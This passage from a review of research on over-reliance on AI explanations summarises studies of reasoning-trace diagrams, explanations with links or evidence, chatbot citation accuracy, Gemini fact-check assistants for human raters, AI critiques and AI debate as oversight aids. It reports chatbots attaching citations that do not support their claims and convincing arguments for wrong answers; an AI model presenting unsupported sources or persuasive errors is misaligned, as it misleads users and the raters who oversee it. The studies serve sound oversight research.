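| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

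A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group was, so the first row could partly reflect greater suspicion. The second row is better evidence, because general suspicion doesn't help anyone locate the error. The differences in time could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues do not give separate numerical acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, but the possible range is narrow because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. Students must have accepted 18% to 29% of the wrong solutions with plain text and 5% to 16% with the diagram, depending on how they judged the single correct one. Students in this sample therefore over-relied less with the diagram, though the experiment cannot show whether they also rejected more correct solutions.

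This result contrasts with that of Nguyen and colleagues, whose colored marks led students to accept more wrong answers. The interactive displays also used color, but they added a summary and broke the solution into steps or showed how one quantity led to another. These additions may have drawn students' attention to the calculation as well as the numbers. Nearly every solution also contained errors, which could have kept the students more alert than they would be in ordinary use.

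School problems take only a few steps. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag for reasoning traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. The tool marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. It uses a language model to split the trace into sentences and identify what each one relies on, checks factual claims against web search results, and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow.

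On 13 traces with errors that people had labeled, the tool found 80% of the faulty sentences. Only 31% of its flags were right, so a user would have to dismiss about two false alarms for every real error. GPT-5 with a simple instruction found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were right. The designers preferred to catch more errors because a user can dismiss a false alarm after a short check but has to search the whole trace for a missed error.

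Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text, or whether they trusted unmarked steps too much.

One user applied the tool to a trace by DeepSeek-R1 about a New York Yankees player's 1977 statistics. The model had first given a figure with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. The user followed the tool's links back to the original doubt, which someone reading only the end of the trace would have missed.

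## Explanations shown with sources or evidence

Someone who can't follow the algebra in a reasoning trace has nothing outside the trace to check it against. Answers to factual questions are easier to check because a web page often settles the question, and chatbots increasingly link to such pages. But links help only if people open them, and a convincing explanation may make people feel they don't need to. Two experiments tested explanations shown with the material behind them. The researchers drew opposite conclusions about whether explanations cause over-reliance, although their results differed less than their conclusions did.

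### Answers with explanations, links or both

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Each person saw each of these four formats once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

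ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer to each question and one for the wrong answer. To get the links, the researchers gave the same requests to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and randomly picked three of the pages it listed. The pages were all real and relevant, and they mostly gave accurate information, even when the request was to defend a wrong answer. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

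| | Answer alone | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Confidence, correct answers (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence, wrong answers (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wrote a follow-up question, correct answers | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
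| Wrote a follow-up question, wrong answers | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

The d′ values follow from the agreement rates. Without links, explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

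Even so, by the accuracy formula, people would be more accurate with an explanation and links than with links alone if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. People also did better with the two together than with an explanation alone, both when the AI's answer was correct and when it was wrong. A chatbot that already writes explanations should therefore add links, at least if they are as good as the ones tested here.

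Explanations also seem to have satisfied people whether or not the answer was right. When a wrong answer came on its own, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question, although they knew they would get no reply. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, only 27.6% did, almost the same share as for correct answers. Links also reduced follow-up questions, but less so when the answer was wrong.

### Questions that most people get wrong

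People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, which is why d′ is negative in that column. This is probably because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers wrote 32 questions based on facts in two *Weird But True* books from National Geographic Kids, tested them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Many people would say yes because they don't know that echidnas also lay eggs, so a yes from Theta would confirm what they already believed.

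Some of the people who agreed with a wrong answer would therefore have given it without the AI. The experiment had no group without AI, so their share can only be estimated roughly. If Theta's answer alone pulled people towards it equally strongly on the d′ scale whether it was right or wrong, about 43% of people would have answered correctly on their own, which fits the trial run. On that assumption, Theta's wrong answers raised the share of people giving them from about 57% to 78%, and its correct answers raised the share from about 43% to 67%.

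On questions where people's hunches are usually right, a wrong answer would contradict the hunch, so more people would presumably reject it. The 78.2% and 82.8% figures are therefore a poor guide to over-reliance in general. The differences between the columns are more informative because the researchers randomly assigned the same 12 questions to all of them. Even these differences might change with easier questions, since links can help most when people's hunches are wrong.

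### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, but concluded that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not.

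The researchers observed these contradictions but did not assign them. They compared three questions with nine others, and the two groups of questions may also have differed in how firmly people held the wrong belief.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 604 people answers from an AI system called Theta, always with an explanation and never with links. They put contradictions into half of the explanations for correct answers and half of those for wrong ones. People agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines, agreement when the explanation contradicted itself was lower, at 57%.

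Contradictions within an explanation make people more doubtful, although most people still accepted the answer. A contradiction helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with wrong ones. This was true of ChatGPT's original explanations, since none of those for correct answers contradicted themselves. In the later experiment, contradictions were equally common with correct and wrong answers, so anyone who treated them as a warning would have rejected correct answers too.

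Removing a contradiction can also make an error harder to catch. In its original argument that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs, ChatGPT mentioned that echidnas lay eggs, a contradiction that a careful reader could notice. Chen and colleagues used a consistent version, which contained the claim that no other mammals lay eggs, "including echidnas or marsupials". A reader can catch that error only by knowing about echidnas or looking them up.

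### How often people opened the links

Kim and colleagues found that people opened at least one link in about 28% of cases without an explanation and in 22% to 25% of cases with one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could.

People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who left the links closed, but they still agreed with the wrong answer the other 63% of the time. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful. When Theta was wrong and links were available, people opened a link and then rejected the answer in only about 9% of cases.

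People who were given links but didn't open them still rejected slightly more wrong answers than people who had no links (24.2% compared with 19.5%). *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit of links may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from what the pages contained. That could explain why people accepted more correct answers, but not why they rejected more wrong ones, because the links beside wrong answers looked just as credible.

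How often people click on sources also depends on the setting. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. They checked the sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave any, perhaps partly because someone was watching.

### Evidence in the same window

Warren and colleagues made sources easy to open. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Beside each claim, participants saw an AI verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened short evidence documents in the same window. The AI was a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers chose claims so that four of its eight verdicts were wrong.

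One group saw no added explanation. Another saw a verdict explanation, which used the evidence to justify the verdict. The third saw an uncertainty explanation, which listed the passages that raised or lowered the AI's certainty.

The two kinds of explanation could give different impressions of the same evidence. The AI judged the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics to be true, with 73% certainty. The verdict explanation quoted a statement that "the vast majority of brands" use plastic and concluded that exposure was "nearly universal". The uncertainty explanation quoted the same document as saying "Yes, but not all tea bags", which refutes the claim, but presented this only as a reason for less certainty.

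| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The researchers expected uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance. People who saw them used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest correct ones, and all the differences in use could be due to chance. Some of these explanations were hard to follow. For a claim about background checks on gun buyers, one reason given for certainty was that "gun buyers" in the claim matched "gun" in the evidence. One participant described the AI as sometimes "very contradictory and confused".

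Explanations clearly reduced how much evidence people opened. Most people without an explanation opened both documents for every claim, but only a little over half of those with one did. Opening less evidence had no measurable effect on how well people judged the AI's verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence. For example, the AI wrongly accepted the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain without a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 soccer tournament. Its verdict explanation quoted, as confirmation, a sentence placing him "among many other captains who wore normal armbands", so a reader could see the mistake without opening either document.

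### Did evidence stop explanations from causing over-reliance?

Warren and colleagues conclude that, unlike in earlier studies, explanations do not necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence. Their data only weakly support this difference, because verdict explanations raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, close to the 4.6-point rise that Kim and colleagues found without links.

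The experiment was also too small to rule out a larger effect. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized difference between groups, but not a small one. Even on the generous assumption that every judgment was independent, the true effect of verdict explanations on the use of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point decrease to a 12-point increase. That range includes the 8.7-point increase Kim and colleagues found when they added explanations to links.

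*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a thesis that includes the paper by Warren and colleagues, which Jingyi Sun co-authored, as a chapter. Its fact-checking experiment is the same one, with the same 208 people and the same results, so it doesn't count as a replication.

The thesis adds a separate test of over-reliance, which again found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.31). It also reports that people followed the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they said they had not. Sun does not separate correct verdicts from wrong ones in these figures, so the evidence may have helped people find errors or only made them more cautious. People may also have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the AI. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

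### Why people followed far fewer wrong verdicts

The experiments differ more in how often people followed wrong answers. People agreed with 77% of Theta's wrong answers when they had both an explanation and links. In the experiment that showed evidence in the same window, people used about 36% of the wrong verdicts, averaged over the three groups.

One reason is that far more people looked at the evidence when it was in the window. Only 15% of the people in the links experiment opened a link every time they could, while 64% of those with evidence in the window opened both documents for every claim. Opening a box takes less effort than visiting a website and finding the relevant part. The explanations in the window also referred to the evidence by number, so readers knew where to look.

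The two studies also gave people different choices. Kim and colleagues asked for one of two answers, so rejecting Theta's answer meant committing to the opposite one. Warren and colleagues asked whether to "use AI prediction" or "do more research", so someone who was unsure could choose more research without deciding that the AI was wrong. That option lowers the use of both wrong and correct verdicts, and people declined to use about 27% of the correct ones.

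Warren and colleagues first tried a true-or-false question on three people, who often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To draw attention to the AI, they changed the question and added a five-minute limit for each claim. People who have good evidence and enough time may not need the AI's explanation, or even its verdict. Neither experiment had a group that saw the evidence without a verdict. Other researchers have tested that kind of help on raters checking sentences by Google's Gemini.

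The instructions also removed a hard part of fact-checking, deciding whether to believe a source. They asked people to assume that all the evidence was "reasonably reliable" and to set aside what they already knew. The researchers left out the names of the sources so that people's opinions of the sources would not affect the results. Many participants wanted the names, and some looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics. In the tea bag example, both documents came from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, and someone outside the experiment might well have trusted them less for that reason.

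Finally, the evidence was short and usually decisive. For example, one wrong verdict was that Lagan Valley is not among the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but the first sentence of the second document on that claim stated that it is. Few searches return a sentence that settles a claim so clearly. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had ten Wikipedia passages as well as ChatGPT's explanation still accepted 57% of its wrong verdicts.

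With only four wrong verdicts, a single odd claim could also affect the results. One of the four was about whether the economy is the top issue for college students. The published materials give the AI's verdict on this claim as "true" in one place and "false" in another. The explanations argue for "false", so "true" is probably a misprint.

### Whether citations support the sentences they follow

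The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to real and mostly accurate pages, but chatbots' own citations are less dependable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. An AI model judged topic and support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions about support by hand.

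| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations did not support the claims they were attached to. A hurried reader could miss this, because they might check only that a link opens and that the page is about the right subject. Nearly all of the citations pass those two checks. The companies have since released newer models.

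The test may have been too strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so the judge may have checked some sentences against a page cited only for later ones. Claims also failed when the judge was uncertain.

Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The results evidently depend a lot on the questions and the scoring.

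Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools, mainly to search and read pages. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that had support fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. A long report with dozens of citations may therefore look better researched than a short one even when its individual sentences are less reliable.

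A system can also find good support for a sentence but cite the wrong source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes sentences that the system's material does not fully support from supported sentences that have no citation or cite only some of the sources they need. Someone who opens the cited page and doesn't find the fact there can't tell whether the system lacked support or cited it incorrectly, and might reject a true statement.

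*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots based their responses mostly on pages they had found, but a notable share of claims matched pages they had found but did not cite. Claims that matched none of the pages were often inaccurate.

Chatbots give many answers without searching the web. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question may therefore get an explanation with no links, and Kim and colleagues found the most over-reliance in that condition.

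Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could do harm by making an answer look trustworthy, but they did not test this. One remedy is to cite a passage instead of a whole page. Anthropic offers developers a feature that records the exact location of supporting text in a document, so a chatbot could show that text beside the claim. Readers would not have to search the page for it, but an AI can still misread the passage it quotes, as with the claim about Ronaldo.

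## Human raters checking Gemini's sentences

Showing people a passage without an AI's interpretation is one way to keep them from being misled when the AI misreads it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people paid to check sentences written by Gemini. Some saw only the quotations an AI assistant had found, and others also saw its reasoning, its judgment or both.

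### Why developers need people to check

Developers use human judgments to train and evaluate models. Wen and colleagues showed that raters who approve convincing errors can teach a model to make more of them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect that even experienced experts will eventually need help to judge models' output reliably.

An AI can also do the checking. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working without it. But people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore tested whether having people rate only those sentences would improve the overall result, and whether the AI could still help people rate them.

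The sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, three specially trained raters decided whether it was accurate, and the majority view became the correct label.

### How the assistant reaches a judgment

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

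1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, and a program confirms that they match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence shows about each claim and rates the claim.
5. It judges the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

In one example, the assistant checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes an adult daily requirement of 40 mg from one page and a figure of 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries from another. In its reasoning, it compares the two figures and concludes that the claim is accurate. A rater who sees only the quotations has to make that comparison themselves.

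The researchers ran the whole procedure 50 times for each sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The majority judgment became the AI's answer, and

confidence = outputs that agree with the majority ÷ all valid outputs

If 20 of 33 outputs label a sentence accurate and 13 label it inaccurate, the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because there are only two answers. It predicted the AI's accuracy fairly well.

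Raters saw only one of the outputs that agreed with the majority, chosen by a second model trained on people's preferences between fact-checks. When the majority was wrong, the second model may have chosen an unusually convincing argument for the wrong answer.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The routing rule was that people rated a sentence if the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's judgment stood otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, or 14.6%, to people. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92.4% of the rest, so

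overall accuracy = 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Right on the 280 | Right on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help, majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with quoted evidence, majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Routing sentences to people who had evidence cut the number of errors from about 236 to 167, fewer than either the AI or the people made alone. Most of the studies that Fok and Weld reviewed had not found that people and AI did better together than either did alone.

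The gain from evidence may be smaller than it appears in the table. The ratings without help came from the first round, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. When more practiced raters later judged the doubtful sentences without help, overall accuracy was 90.3%. Practice might therefore explain about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, although the number of votes per sentence also differed. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the result is probably somewhat inflated.

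### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people each to find out which parts of the fact-check helped. Everyone could search the web. One group had no help from the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw a contrastive explanation made up of two full outputs with opposite judgments.

The table shows how often raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help. Raters who saw the evidence always saw search results too. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published results.

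| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) |
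| Evidence, reasoning, judgments, confidence | 84% (better) | About 47% (worse) |
| Judgment | Better | No clear change |
| Judgment, confidence | Better | About 53% (worse) |
| Two opposed outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters with evidence were right 73.3% of the time overall, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. One caption in the paper lists the figure for raters without help as 69.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the separate results for right and wrong AI judgments.

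Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments to the evidence helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly canceled out, and overall accuracy was 69.8%. Raters without help never saw the AI's judgments, but they agreed with 71% of the correct ones and about 38% of the wrong ones. With evidence, the figures were 79% and 36%, and with reasoning and judgments as well, they were 86% and about 55%. Evidence made raters better at telling right judgments from wrong ones, raising d′ from about 0.85 to 1.18. Adding the reasoning and judgments mostly made them agree with the AI more, and d′ was about 0.95.

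The judgment alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, but this does not show that it is safe. When the AI was wrong, the estimated harm in the three groups that saw either the judgment alone or reasoning without judgments was between about half and nearly all of the harm from a judgment with confidence. Chance could explain the smaller effects and why only some of them reached significance.

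The case for evidence is also uncertain. Evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but with nine displays compared against the same group, one such result by chance would not be very surprising. It did significantly better than the two opposed outputs and the judgment with confidence, but not than the other six displays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose slightly with evidence, from 61.5% to 64.0%, but this does not rule out harm. If this estimate is about as precise as the others, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10.

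Raters were right 64.9% of the time when they saw the two opposed outputs, slightly less often than with no help. Two-sided explanations had looked more promising for exam answers. In this study, the assistant had not learned to argue for both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest one, so many people may have ignored it.

In a separate test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, the accuracy of raters working without AI help rose from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But reasoning with judgments still lowered accuracy on those sentences. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher pay had reduced over-reliance, perhaps because the errors there were easier to see.

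All the displays made people slower, and search results on their own took the longest.

### Wrong judgments with good evidence

These results cover only sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was often wrong. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, people shown the AI's reasoning and judgments would be more accurate than people shown only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. The AI did even better on those sentences without human help, so the routing rule did not send them to people.

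People ask chatbots about all kinds of things, including questions that chatbots almost always get right, so hiding the reasoning could lower users' overall accuracy even if it helped with the hard questions. A chatbot could instead hide its judgment only when its confidence is low, but this would work only as well as the confidence measure.

It is also unclear why evidence did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the AI's final judgment was right, not by whether its evidence was good. The assistant could have found an accurate, relevant quotation and misread it, in which case a rater who saw only the quotation would have had what they needed to judge the sentence correctly. If the assistant had missed the best source or quoted an unreliable one, showing the quotation could have misled raters.

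The same uncertainty applies to the experiment with links from Perplexity, which mostly led to accurate pages. The result shows that people did well with this assistant's evidence, but not whether they could spot bad evidence. To find out, researchers would have to grade the evidence separately and report how people did when it was poor.

### What changed with practice

In a later round, the researchers tested the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Without help, the raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time without help, slightly above the 73.3% that people with evidence had reached earlier.

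Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The full display of evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The same display without the confidence score did not significantly affect accuracy on those sentences.

A likely reason is that the raters had improved and the assistant had not. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so a rater who switched to its view gave up a better judgment more often than before. The practiced raters may also have become good enough at searching to find similar evidence themselves. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adapting the help to the raters' skill. An assistant that helps new employees might therefore need a different display, or no display, after a few months.

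### Written critiques for raters

An AI can also help raters by pointing out what is wrong with an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some people also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. In one summary, the story took place in "a medieval kingdom", and a useful critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

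The researchers had asked some writers to plant a flaw that would be hard to spot. People found these flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. About the same share of their criticisms was valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so the critiques did not make them less careful. But people wrote more criticisms when they had critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones.

In an earlier trial, people who had to choose between answers made significantly better choices when they read critiques written by other people. The model's critiques brought only small gains, which could have been due to chance. The model could evidently find faults, but not necessarily the ones that determined which answer was better.

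McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. People who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone. The human reviewers therefore contributed mainly by deleting some of CriticGPT's false alarms.

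The same paper describes a test on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a rater who saw its critique lowered the score substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low scores to only 6% of such answers. Part of that gap must come from the choice of answers, because the raters with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The lower ratings are also not necessarily more accurate.

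In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly on exam questions in mathematics and English. Their 32 participants chose an answer after seeing two AI answers, two answers with two AI critiques of them, or the answers and critiques with a further layer of critiques.

| | Two AI answers | With critiques | With critiques of the critiques |
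|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

The first layer of critiques raised accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 1.6 to 4.7. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgments per cell, which would make the gains one, two and five more correct answers. Those gains are too small to show that the critiques helped, and there is no evidence here that more layers would help.

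### Debates with human judges

A debate between two AI systems gives people written arguments for both sides, with replies. In earlier experiments, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but longer debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the people judging could not.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Participants answered, took part in three rounds with two opposed GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, and answered again. They could ask questions, and the AI systems cited sources. The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time.

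Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The detailed results give the two acceptance rates:

| | Before hearing the adviser | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the adviser when it was right | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Agreed with the adviser when it was wrong | 39.1% | 62.6% |

The single adviser raised agreement by about as much when it was wrong (23.5 points) as when it was right (22 points). The d′ rose only slightly, from about 0.58 to 0.67. Average accuracy stayed flat because the adviser was wrong so often. If these rates held, people with a single adviser would be more accurate than people with a debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

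*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, as the debaters, and the questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would probably misjudge a claim about how the United States had regulated them.

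Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

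Another group read the debates before discussing them with other participants. Their accuracy rose by a similar amount after reading, from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118). Their accuracy did not rise further after the discussion.

The two studies together make it fairly likely that a debate with replies can improve people's judgment when they start out unsure or mistaken. Neither study included people who spent the same time reconsidering the question or reading original sources without an AI's arguments. Carro and colleagues therefore cannot say whether their debates helped people more than a page of good evidence would have.
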